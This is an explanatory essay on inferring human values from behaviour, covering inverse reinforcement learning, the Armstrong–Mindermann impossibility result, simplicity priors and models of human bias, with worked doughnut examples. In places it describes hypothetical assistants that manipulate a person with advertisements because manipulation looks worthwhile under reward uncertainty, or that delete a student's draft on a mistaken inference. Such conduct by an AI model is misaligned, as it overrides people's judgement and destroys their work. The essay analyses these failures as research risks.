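
A wrong value for a parameter such as γ is at least visible in the model. In 2017, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans drew attention to errors that are harder to notice because the observer has left something out. For example, people act on information the observer doesn't have, and they put up with unpleasant things now for the sake of distant goals.

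Suppose the doughnut buyer values fruit 1 unit of utility more than a doughnut and follows the Boltzmann rule with β equal to 1. When both are available, the buyer chooses a doughnut only 27% of the time. But the greengrocer closes early on 60% of evenings, and the buyer, who knows which evenings those are, always buys a doughnut then. Overall, about 71% of the purchases are doughnuts, and an observer who thinks fruit was always available will infer that the buyer values a doughnut 0.9 units more than fruit. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of mistake, a wrong list of the available options, and found that it can be catastrophic.

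The economists' standard models allow for influences that the observer can't see, but assume that these are independent from one evening to the next and favour no option systematically. A greengrocer who closes early most evenings breaks that assumption, because the unseen closures push every affected choice in the same direction.

Long-term plans cause a similar problem. Steinhardt and Evans mention a student who studies every night to do well in a test. An observer with records of the evenings but not the test may conclude that the student enjoys studying. Much of the data companies hold, such as a few minutes on one website, is incomplete in the same way and rarely shows what the person was working towards. Even with complete records, the observer has to predict a long series of actions from a distant goal, and small errors in the model can build up.

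The mistake about the student needs a different correction from the mistake about the doughnut buyer. A list of the greengrocer's opening hours would correct the inference about fruit. To correct the inference about studying, the observer would have to consider that there might be a test, and then follow the student long enough to see what happens after it.

### Working with a set of possible rewards

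One response to ambiguity is to infer all the reward functions that fit the behaviour, which researchers call the feasible set. In the doughnut case with a perfect chooser, the feasible set is every c up to 1.11p. An assistant can then act with confidence if the same action is best under every function in the set, and ask or wait if not. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proposes planning with the average of the reward functions in a limited part of the set, which lets the assistant act without waiting. This gives the functions in that part equal weight, a choice the data don't determine.

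Instead of assuming that the person chooses perfectly, the observer can also assume a limit on the size of their mistakes. If buying the nightly doughnut leaves the buyer worse off by at most ε compared with walking past, then 0.9c − p is at most ε, and c is at most (p + ε)/0.9. With ε at half of p, the upper limit on c rises from 1.11p to 1.67p. The set now includes people who would be better off avoiding the bakery. The receipts contain no information about ε, so its value has to come from another source. Without a limit on ε, the purchases no longer rule out any value of c.

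Another approach is to rule out some reward functions from the start. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, the sold-out problem disappears mathematically, because the observer can't assign separate rewards to finding doughnuts and finding none. If only a single step carries reward, shaping can't turn one candidate into another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that this works only if the person's true rewards have the assumed form. The person who hates finding the shelves empty cares about the result as well as the visit, so the simpler description would become wrong once the bakery changed its hours.

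A weaker version of this approach assumes only that some reward functions are more likely than others, for instance because they are simple or reward few things. If the true function has a 95% probability of belonging to the likely group, and the decision model's errors don't prevent correct inference within that group, the inferred function will be equivalent to the true one at least 95% of the time. Ng and Russell's preference for rewards that are mostly zero was an early rule of this sort, though they used it to choose among candidates, not because they had evidence that people's values are like that.

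Skalse and Abate also recommend methods that limit the damage from a wrong answer. Luca Viano and colleagues designed an algorithm for cases where the observer's model of the environment is inaccurate. Borja Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with people's comparisons, so that each could fill gaps in the other. Victoria Krakovna and others have worked on machines that avoid large side effects in case their reward function is wrong. A cautious assistant wouldn't cancel the gym membership, but it might reroute the walk home for a week and see how the person reacts.

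## Why observation cannot separate values from irrationality

A person's behaviour is evidence about their rewards and their decision model only in combination. An observer who tries to learn both from behaviour, to avoid the serious errors a wrong decision model can cause, must therefore assume something about which actions are mistakes. This would be true even if the observer knew everything the person would ever do.

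### A complete record of behaviour

Christiano isolates the difficulty in what he calls the easy goal inference problem, where the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. For the doughnut buyer, the table covers every bakery, price and mood, including combinations that never occur. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, in any reasonable form. Christiano considers this problem wide open, and very hard even when the person makes simple decisions in a toy world.

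No real observer has such a table. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sets theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent from its behaviour alone, even if the agent uses a model of the world. Christiano expects AI to become fairly good at predicting people anyway, so he asks what an assistant would need besides prediction.

An assistant can use the table to copy the person perfectly, but to do better than the person, it has to depart from the table somewhere. When the doughnut buyer buys tonight's doughnut but refuses tomorrow's, the purchase may be the mistake, or the refusal may be, if it comes from guilt about a harmless pleasure. Both theories predict the same behaviour, but under the first the assistant should suggest a route that avoids the bakery, and under the second it should suggest a standing order.

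Developers normally choose the model that predicts the data most accurately, but here the models predict it equally well. The choice matters because the model of the person's errors determines which parts of their behaviour the assistant keeps and which it replaces. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair".

Christiano also doubts that anyone can easily write such a model down. Human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution. The most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values. Describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals may be as hard as describing all of human behaviour. Cognitive science might one day solve the problem, but Christiano thinks it is much more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

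### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave this difficulty a mathematical form. They start from a Markov decision process without its rewards, which can take any values between −1 and 1. A decision model p, which they call a planner, turns a reward function R into a policy π that picks one action in each state. A decomposition of π is a pair (p, R) that produces it:

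p(R) = π

The observer already knows π and the environment completely, so watching the person for longer adds no information. The states can include the person's whole history, so the framework also covers people who remember, learn and change their habits.

Armstrong and Mindermann then prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some decision model p satisfies p(R) = π. One such model outputs π whatever the reward function is, so no amount of observed behaviour can rule out any reward function.

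Excluding models that ignore the rewards, which may seem contrived, doesn't help much. Suppose a person always picks fruit over a doughnut. They might prefer fruit and always pick the option they like best. Or they might prefer doughnuts but confuse the two, acting as if each had the other's value. In both cases the person's choices depend on the rewards, and the choices are the same.

When the observer knows the decision model, new environments can often reduce the ambiguity that remains. They cannot do so here, because the policy already covers every situation.

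The ambiguity can also be costly. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that whatever policy π an assistant follows, its regret for some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible:

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

The maximum on the left is over all reward functions, and the one on the right is over all policies π′ as well. To see why the bound holds, let R be a reward function that allows the largest possible regret. The assistant's regret under R is the value of the best policy minus the value of the assistant's policy. If every reward changes sign, the worst policy becomes the best, so the assistant's regret becomes the value of its policy under R minus the value of the worst policy under R. These two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under R, which is the largest possible regret, so at least one of them must be half that gap or more.

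For example, suppose an assistant has to order either doughnuts or fruit, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The largest possible regret is 2, from ordering something worth −1 when the alternative is worth 1. If the assistant tosses a coin, its expected regret is never more than 1, and no other way of choosing guarantees less.

### The comparison with Hume

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the is–ought problem. David Hume argued that facts about what is do not imply a conclusion about what ought to be unless a further premise connects them. Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought", and they call the missing premises normative assumptions.

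*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) applies the same argument to every method that learns values from data. Someone who picks one answer over another may be expressing a deep commitment, following a whim, conforming, misunderstanding the options or trying to influence the AI's later behaviour, but the recorded choice is the same in each case. Spizzirri argues that developers only move the problem if they assume people have utility functions and use the data to estimate them, because that assumption is itself a normative commitment.

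That seems right, but moving the gap can still be useful, because people can examine and dispute a stated assumption. The comparison with Hume is also inexact. Whether the doughnut buyer will regret the purchase tomorrow is a psychological fact, though their purchases may not reveal it, just as they may not reveal what the buyer believes about the bakery's opening hours. Hume's gap arises when the observer decides that tomorrow's regret should count for more than tonight's pleasure.

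### Degenerate explanations of the doughnut

Scientists often face data that fit endlessly many theories, and they usually prefer the simplest. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a line, but most people would draw the line. This preference, Occam's razor, makes learning possible despite many similar impossibility results. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong recalls thinking at first that it might work here too.

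Armstrong and Mindermann construct three decompositions, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy but offer no useful account of what the person wants. The table applies them to the doughnut buyer, alongside a more sensible decomposition and its reverse.

| Decomposition | How the person chooses | Rewards | What an assistant maximising the rewards does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Counts everything after today at half its worth | 0.4 for a doughnut, −0.6 for a sluggish day | Avoids the bakery |
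| Sensible, reversed | Changes the sign of every reward, then does the same | −0.4 for a doughnut, 0.6 for a sluggish day | Supplies a doughnut every day |
| Indifferent | Buys tonight and refuses tomorrow's, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Changes nothing |
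| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Stops tonight's purchase and has the person accept tomorrow's |

All five rows predict the same purchase and the same refusal. In the sensible row, with γ at 0.9, the doughnut looks worthwhile in the evening because the person counts tomorrow's discomfort as only 0.27, less than the pleasure of 0.4. An assistant that plans without this bias counts the discomfort as 0.54, more than the pleasure, and avoids the bakery. In the reversed row, the same sum has the opposite sign.

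### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann compare the simplicity of these explanations using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can print it.

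Suppose the shortest program for the person's policy is a billion bits long. A program for any decomposition becomes a program for the policy once we add a short instruction to apply the decision model to the rewards. If that instruction takes 100 bits, the program for the decomposition can be at most 100 bits shorter than the shortest program for the policy.

The degenerate decompositions are barely longer than the policy. A program for the indifferent one contains the policy, an instruction to ignore the rewards, and a reward of zero. A program for the greedy one contains the policy, an instruction to reward whatever the policy prescribes, and a short search for the highest reward. If these additions also take about 100 bits, both decompositions are within about 200 bits of the simplest possible. The anti-greedy decomposition is the greedy one with a couple of minus signs added.

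Any decomposition of behaviour into rewards and a decision model, including the sensible one, can be reversed by changing the sign of every reward and making the decision model change it back. The behaviour stays the same. The reversed version need not be longer, since a programmer can describe someone as pursuing benefits or as avoiding harms in about the same number of bits. The behaviour therefore does not show which version correctly describes what the person wants.

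The lengths depend on the programming language. An object's complexity in any two general-purpose languages differs by at most a fixed constant, the length of a translator from one to the other, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. A language could be designed to represent the sensible decomposition by the single symbol 0 and make all the others enormously long. Occam's razor would then select the sensible decomposition, but only because the designer had built that preference into the language.

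Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to reasonable languages. They list the operations that turn any decomposition into a degenerate one or reverse it, such as applying a decision model to a reward function, and call a language c-reasonable if these operations never add more than c bits of complexity. They prove that in any such language, the three degenerate decompositions are at most c bits more complex than the simplest decomposition, and reversing a decomposition changes its complexity by at most c bits. How small c must be for a language to count as reasonable is a matter of judgement.

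A slightly simpler explanation can be far more probable. In the usual version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, so a theory 200 bits longer than another starts out about 10⁶⁰ times less likely. A strict preference for simplicity could therefore still pick the sensible decomposition over the three degenerate ones if it happened to be the shortest. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann also have to show that the sensible decomposition is considerably longer than the degenerate ones.

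### The step without a proof

They do not prove this and doubt that anyone easily could, since formally defining a sensible decomposition would solve most of the problem. They state it as a conjecture and offer three arguments for it.

One argument is that a sensible decomposition contains a huge amount of detail about errors. It must imply not only that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, but also how large the effect is for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy also contains a great deal of detail, including every price the person would pay after hearing every number. The argument therefore works only if the facts about errors add information that no short program could extract from the policy.

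People's judgements about which choices are errors vary. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments for the other side. If two observers can know the same policy but disagree about which choices are mistakes, the way each separates values from errors seems to depend partly on the observer's own culture and history. Still, people might disagree even if the question has a simple answer.

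Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining argument, which they call indicative but not a proof, is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for centuries without finding one.

A defender of Occam's razor can reply that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might work the way their brain does, if the brain contains something like a set of values and a flawed procedure for pursuing them. The sensible decomposition would then be the simplest, and the degenerate ones would be slightly longer because they would have to include it. But if the brain is the tangle of processes that Christiano describes, the shortest program may have no part that corresponds to values, and someone would still have to decide which parts an assistant should serve.

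| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy | Proved |
| Some reward function gives at least half the largest possible regret | Proved by Everitt and colleagues |
| The degenerate decompositions are close to the simplest | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
| Reversing a decomposition barely changes its complexity | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
| A sensible decomposition is considerably more complex | Conjecture with informal arguments |

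NeurIPS published its reviewers' comments on an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). One reviewer objected that a formal theorem in the draft assumed, without justification, that the facts about an agent's errors are complex even for someone who knows its policy. The reviewer considered this a strong assumption. The reviewer also pointed out that the results mean little if the constant that limits how much longer a program can be than the simplest one is large. The number of programs grows exponentially with their length, so being within that constant of the simplest may not be much of a distinction. After reading the researchers' response, the reviewer was convinced by their explanation of the assumption and raised the paper's score, but still saw little new in the regret bound. A second reviewer praised the generality of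 the results, and the third complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on humans.

The theorems hold for any policy, so the lack of experiments doesn't affect them. It matters more for the conjecture, which depends on how people behave.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Physicists also split what they observe into laws of nature and starting conditions. They could instead propose an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that ever happens. If the possibility of such a split doesn't undermine physics, it is fair to ask why a similar one should undermine the inference of preferences.

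*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, but the difference doesn't matter for predicting what will happen. Differences between reward functions that fit the same behaviour do matter, because an assistant acts on the reward function itself. In the discussion below the article, one commenter imagines an AI that notices someone drinking coffee every morning and concludes that they would rather not drink it but can't wake up without it. By similar reasoning, an AI could conclude that people want heroin and avoid it only by mistake, since they would happily keep taking it once they had tried it.

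The contrast is not quite complete, because physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and they can't work that out from a law that merely lists events. But they can often run an experiment to find out. The easy goal inference problem already includes the results of every such experiment on the person's behaviour, and both the coffee theory and the heroin theory can fit all of those results.

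### People agree about many mistakes

Most people would immediately reject the heroin theory and agree that a social security number shouldn't affect the price of chocolate. If humans can work out each other's values by watching and listening, a machine should be able to do the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely separate each other's values from their irrationality, and that their judgements often match. But the theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they didn't learn from observation alone. They compare judging irrationality to social skills, which feel easy to those who have them but are very hard to program.

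This agreement makes the problem look less hopeless, since a machine that somehow acquired the shared assumptions could make the same judgements. But the agreement is strongest in the easy cases. People who agree about heroin may disagree about a nightly doughnut, and they disagree about Allais's problem even after reflection.

### Words, brains and experiments

Asking the person which choice is the mistake adds no information, because Christiano's table already includes their reply to any question. Trusting those replies over the purchases is often reasonable, but it takes a normative assumption of the kind the theorem shows is necessary.

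Looking inside the brain can provide information that behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against Bob and has to call his bet or fold. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite motives lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could inspect the program to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when they were high or low.

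However, the observer would have to know what the parts of the program stand for, and the parts of a human brain have no labels. Even fully understanding a program may not reveal what it values. Armstrong describes a machine that keeps pressing one button until someone presses a switch, then presses another button until someone presses the switch again. Three explanations fit its whole program. The machine may always want to press the first button, in which case the switch works like forced brain surgery. It may always want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may change what it enjoys.

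Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a person who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail at unknown rates, and learns which to prefer. A biased person mistakes some failures for successes, or the reverse. Suppose one bakery's doughnuts are good half the time and another's 30% of the time, and the person wrongly remembers 40% of the bad ones as good. The first bakery then seems good 70% of the time and the second 58%. The person's visits will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person in a town where 70% and 58% are the true rates. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the visits can never tell the two people apart. In their simulations, classifiers that tried were right 50% of the time.

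An observer can detect confirmation bias more easily by making an option fail on purpose. People with this bias reinterpret bad results as good when they are already confident. If a bakery's doughnuts are bad many times in a row, an unbiased person stops going, while someone with a strong enough bias keeps going back. In one set of simulations, 16 forced failures in a row separated the two types almost completely. The method can fail when the misperception doesn't depend on the person's existing beliefs. For example, if someone forgets some good doughnuts but remembers every bad one correctly, the observer learns nothing about the bias from forced failures.

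Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to these interventions, because a complete policy already includes how the person reacts to 16 bad doughnuts in a row. The interventions work because the observer assumes only two types of person exist and both learn by the same rule, but someone who keeps going back might instead be loyal to the baker. Biechy and colleagues say their guarantees hold only within the models they assume. They also warn that 16 failures would be far too disruptive in real life, and that observers should never be allowed to fabricate outcomes.

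*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* also depends on the assumption that people's errors diminish with experience. Even then, it proves guarantees for only some inference methods and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

An assistant that can influence people may also create the evidence it learns from. If it shows the doughnut buyer a manipulative advertisement and they buy twice as many, it could conclude either that they have come to love doughnuts or that it has overridden their judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a small chance that the first explanation is true can make manipulation look worthwhile to the assistant, provided the new desire is easy enough to satisfy.

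### Other kinds of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. A measure that includes running time might favour the sensible decomposition, since a human brain has to decide quickly. Armstrong and Mindermann considered two such measures. Neither counts against the indifferent decomposition, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy one is slower, since it has to run the policy once for every available action to find which one earns the reward. But if the decision model can read the program that computes the rewards, it can find the policy inside and run it only once.

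Penalising the complexity of only one part doesn't help either, because the indifferent decomposition has the simplest possible rewards and the greedy one has a very simple decision model. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes both, but a mixture of the two can still meet this requirement, such as one that treats the person as indifferent on some days and greedy on others. In his introduction to Armstrong's article, the AI researcher Rohin Shah notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the penalties developers normally use to keep machine learning models simple. He still takes the proof as a sign that such penalties would be insufficient.

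A comment on *Reward learning summary* proposes favouring competent decision models instead. It scores each model by the average reward the model would earn if given a random reward function, with simpler functions more likely to be drawn. Models with higher scores count as more probable, on the theory that evolution favours creatures that get what they want. The indifferent and anti-greedy models would score badly. But a model of perfect choice scores highest, and it fits any behaviour if the person is rewarded for whatever they do. To avoid concluding that the person chooses perfectly, the observer must also penalise complicated reward functions, and then decide how much competence to give up for a simpler reward function. That decision largely determines how many of the person's actions count as mistakes. Vanessa Kosoy has since developed a measure that makes a related trade-off.

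### How many assumptions are enough?

The theorem may matter little if a few uncontroversial assumptions rule out most of the dangerous reward functions. One commenter on Armstrong's article describes going into the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich. A reward function under which the commenter really wanted to stab themselves is absurd, and rejecting all such functions removes a large share of the dangerous ones.

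Armstrong agrees that the degenerate decompositions are easy to exclude, because it takes very little information to assume that people are neither always rational nor always anti-rational. But he expects many other wrong reward functions to remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He argues that a developer who added enough assumptions to exclude them all would have written out the person's values by hand. The commenter was not persuaded that simple constraints would fail, and neither tested a specific set of constraints.

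How much this matters depends on what the remaining candidates disagree about. The bound of half the largest regret applies only if every reward function is possible. An observer who assumes that people usually act in their own interest can rule out the reversed explanation of the doughnut, but either the purchase or the refusal could still be the mistake. An assistant that guesses wrong would deprive the person of some pleasure or leave them with some sluggish mornings, which is far from the worst case.

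One of the conference reviewers similarly noted that existing methods often perform well without recovering the true reward. Christiano agrees that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally. He does not expect them to be good enough for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences spread well beyond any one domain.

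## Modelling and learning specific human biases

Many human mistakes follow a pattern. People give in to the same temptations, hold on to the same false beliefs and stop planning too soon. An observer who knows the pattern can build it into the decision model. Otherwise, the observer can try to learn it from data. Both approaches depend on what the observer assumes about the mistakes.

### Temptation and false beliefs

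A model can correctly predict that someone will smoke every day and still be wrong about what they value, if they regret every cigarette. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this example to argue for inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together.

The main characters, Alice and Beth, are walking to a meal in a small town with two doughnut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Both discount hyperbolically, so a utility d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. Each place gives separate utilities on arrival and one step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards.

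Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 on arrival and −4 a step later, and the café is worth 2 on arrival and 4 a step later. In total, the café is worth 6 and a doughnut only 2. From the starting point, the options look like this:

| Option | Steps away | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| First doughnut shop | 5 | 0.43 |
| Second doughnut shop | 6 | 0.36 |
| Café by the short route | 8 | 0.62 |
| Café by the longer route | 11 | 0.47 |

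Alice is naive, like the gym-goer who buys a membership and never uses it. She sets off for the café by the short route, which passes the second doughnut shop, and expects to keep to her plan. But when she reaches the shop's door, a doughnut is worth 6 − 4/2 = 4 to her, while the café, two steps further on, is worth only 2/3 + 4/4 = 1.67, so she goes in.

Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, so she knows that the short route would end in a doughnut worth 0.36. She takes the longer route, which avoids the shop. If that route were closed, she would go straight to the first doughnut shop, since she would end up with a doughnut anyway.

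In the model, Alice and Beth differ only in how they predict their own later choices. Alice assumes that when she reaches the shop door, she will value the doughnut as she does now, from six steps away. Beth predicts each later choice with the delay reset to zero, because she will be measuring delay from that point when she makes the choice.

The algorithm starts with many combinations of utilities, beliefs about which places are open, values of k, amounts of random noise and types of person (consistent, naive or sophisticated), all equally likely within fixed ranges. It then gives more weight to the combinations that make the observed route more probable.

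Alice's route makes little sense for a consistent person. Someone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer shop, and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking. The algorithm therefore infers that she either chooses very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, her route limits how much she can value the café. If there is no noise, k and the doughnut's utilities are as above, and the café's two utilities stay in the same ratio, the café's total utility must be between about 4.1 and 14.4. Below that range she would have headed for the first doughnut shop, and above it she would have walked past the second.

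If the noodle shop on the longer route was closed, Beth may instead have gone that way for noodles, then settled for the café when she found the shop shut. Her route is evidence that she likes noodles if she believed the shop was open, but not if she knew it was closed.

The algorithm can also infer that someone prefers the option they choose less often. In one example, a person goes to a doughnut shop on two outings and takes a longer route to a café on a third. The algorithm gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that they prefer doughnuts and treats the trip to the café as noise.

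### How the inferences compare with people's

Evans and colleagues showed the same routes to human subjects. In one experiment, 120 people saw two earlier outings that suggested a preference for the café, then rated explanations of Alice's route or Beth's. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

Another 71 people wrote their own explanations, without seeing earlier outings or knowing whether the walker had accurate beliefs. False beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation. For example, Alice might not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open, or she might have liked the other one better. The algorithm and the human subjects agreed on the three leading explanations for each route. Temptation ranked lower here because it explains the routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

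In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three outings, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the café. The reported margin of error is seven percentage points, so this result is compatible with an even split. The explanations are better evidence that the algorithm's reasoning somewhat resembles people's.

Alice and Beth have no real preferences to check the algorithm's inferences against, so agreement with people doesn't show that those inferences are accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. If so, the experiments show that the algorithm includes some of those assumptions. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a standard that doesn't rely on human judgement.

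False beliefs also affect how people judge machines. Gong and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* that people's feedback on a robot depends on how they think it works. Someone who doesn't realise that a robot can't climb stairs may rate it poorly for taking a ramp, and the robot may wrongly infer that they dislike ramps.

### Plans that stop too early

Alice and Beth can see every route through their town, but most real problems are too large to plan from start to finish. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) therefore models people who plan a little, act, and then plan again.

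Each time such a person reaches the end of a plan or meets something unexpected, they draw a random limit on how many future situations they will consider. They usually explore the situations that seem closest to the goal, but sometimes explore others. When they reach the limit, they follow the partial plan they have so far. The observer simulates many people with different goals, extends their plans only as far as the observed actions require, and gives less weight to those whose plans don't match these actions.

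One test is a game in which a player collects keys to open doors and reach one of three gems. Each key works once. A player who looks only a few steps ahead may spend a key on a door that brings them nearer to the blue gem, then be unable to open the next door or ever reach the gem. An observer can still infer that they wanted the blue gem.

The Boltzmann rule handles some of these mistakes badly. If a player walks towards the yellow gem and then turns back, the rule treats each step back as a fairly likely random error, so an observer who uses it keeps favouring the yellow gem. An observer who models planning infers that the player has found a better plan for a different gem. In a pilot study, eight people judged the player's goal at several points in ten games. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the planning model's and at 0.51 with the Boltzmann rule's.

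Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often each method's top guess three-quarters of the way through an episode was the true goal. They let one version of the Boltzmann method see the person's whole path in advance, which gave it an unfair advantage.

| Task | Possible goals | Planning model | Boltzmann rule | Boltzmann rule, path known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
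| Keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann method did no better than chance in the keys and servers tasks because its calculations had not converged, though it averaged 154 seconds per step on the keys task, compared with 0.86 for the planning model. These results reflect speed more than which decision model is right. With the path known in advance, the Boltzmann method was right more often in all four tasks, though it was less confident in three of them. On the blocks task, for example, it gave the true goal a probability of 45%, compared with 90% for the planning model.

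The planning model also had an advantage because it had generated the imperfect paths in these tests. On paths from five real people, its top guess at the same stage was right 79% of the time for keys and gems and 73% for blocks. In every test, the observer had a short list of possible goals that included the correct one.

### When a known bias helps

Biases can reveal preferences that perfectly consistent choices would hide. A consistent person who likes the café best walks straight there, whether they value doughnuts almost as much as the café or not at all, while Beth's detour shows that doughnuts tempt her.

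In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this effect in simulation. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, and changed one part at a time. For instance, lowering the discount factor gives a short-sighted person, and inflating the probability of good outcomes gives an optimist.

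One study tested eight biases in 20 small random environments, with an observer who knew the exact decision model and had to identify the rewards from 64 possibilities. After 30 observed actions, seven of the eight biases, each at its most helpful strength, made inference more accurate than perfect choice did. The exception was prospect bias, in which people weigh losses differently from gains and respond less to each further unit of either. Optimism helped most. At many other strengths, especially extreme ones, the biases made inference worse.

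A driving simulation shows why a bias can help an observer infer preferences. A driver has to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the observer wants to know which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer learns almost nothing. Among drivers who plan only three steps ahead, those who care most about speed swerve off the road to overtake. The observer then gains about half the information needed to identify the weight.

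Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks to a robot, but this would help only an observer who knew about the training. In their simulations, when the person had one of these biases and the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality, the observer's inferences could be worse than its initial guess. For example, if a short-sighted person takes a small nearby reward without noticing a large one further away, the observer concludes that the large reward can't be much better.

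The observer can avoid this even with an imperfect model. In many of the simulations, knowing the type of bias but not its strength still gave much better results than the Boltzmann rule. So did mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another, where the two forms were a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon.

In a related result, *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that when people make yes-or-no decisions, greater uncertainty makes their preferences easier to identify. Suppose someone decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. If the forecast is always certain rain or sunshine, their choices don't show how much they mind getting wet compared with carrying an umbrella for nothing. A 30% chance of rain makes them weigh one mistake against the other. The paper also proves that uncertainty can allow an observer to identify these preferences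 exactly, even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

### Learning the biases from data

All these methods require someone to guess which biases matter. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives an example of how a wrong guess could do harm. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An assistant that assumes the student is a hyperbolic discounter might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

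Shah and colleagues tried to learn the decision model instead. They represented it as a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a policy. The network repeatedly updates the value of each square on the map from the values of its neighbours, as a standard planning algorithm does, but it learns the details of the update from data. The network is differentiable, so the observer can calculate how a small change to its weights or to the rewards would alter the policy. To make the network reproduce the person's actions, the observer adjusts the weights if the rewards are known, or the rewards if the weights are known.

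Adjusting both without further assumptions leads straight back to the impossibility theorem. The researchers therefore assume that the person plans in the same way in similar environments, and they add one of two further assumptions:

- **Known rewards:** The observer knows what the person wants in some tasks, learns the decision model from those, and uses it to infer the rewards in the rest.
- **Near-optimal planning:** The person plans almost perfectly. The observer first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the weights and rewards together to fit the person.

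They tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated people in random mazes with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Six chose without noise: a perfect planner, a naive discounter, a sophisticated discounter, a short-sighted planner, one who overestimated the chance that a move would work as intended, and one who underestimated it. The other six were the same but with Boltzmann noise in their choices. Each score is the reward a perfect planner would earn by using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

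| Method | People without noise | People with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect choice, exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |
| Assume perfect choice, neural network | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality, neural network | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learn from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learn from near-optimal planning | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy lowers performance far more than learning the biases raises it. This is true for people without noise, for whom an exact planner with a slightly wrong decision model beats both learning methods by about nine points. It isn't true overall, because the exact planner assumes that nobody chooses at random and falls to 48.1 with noisy people.

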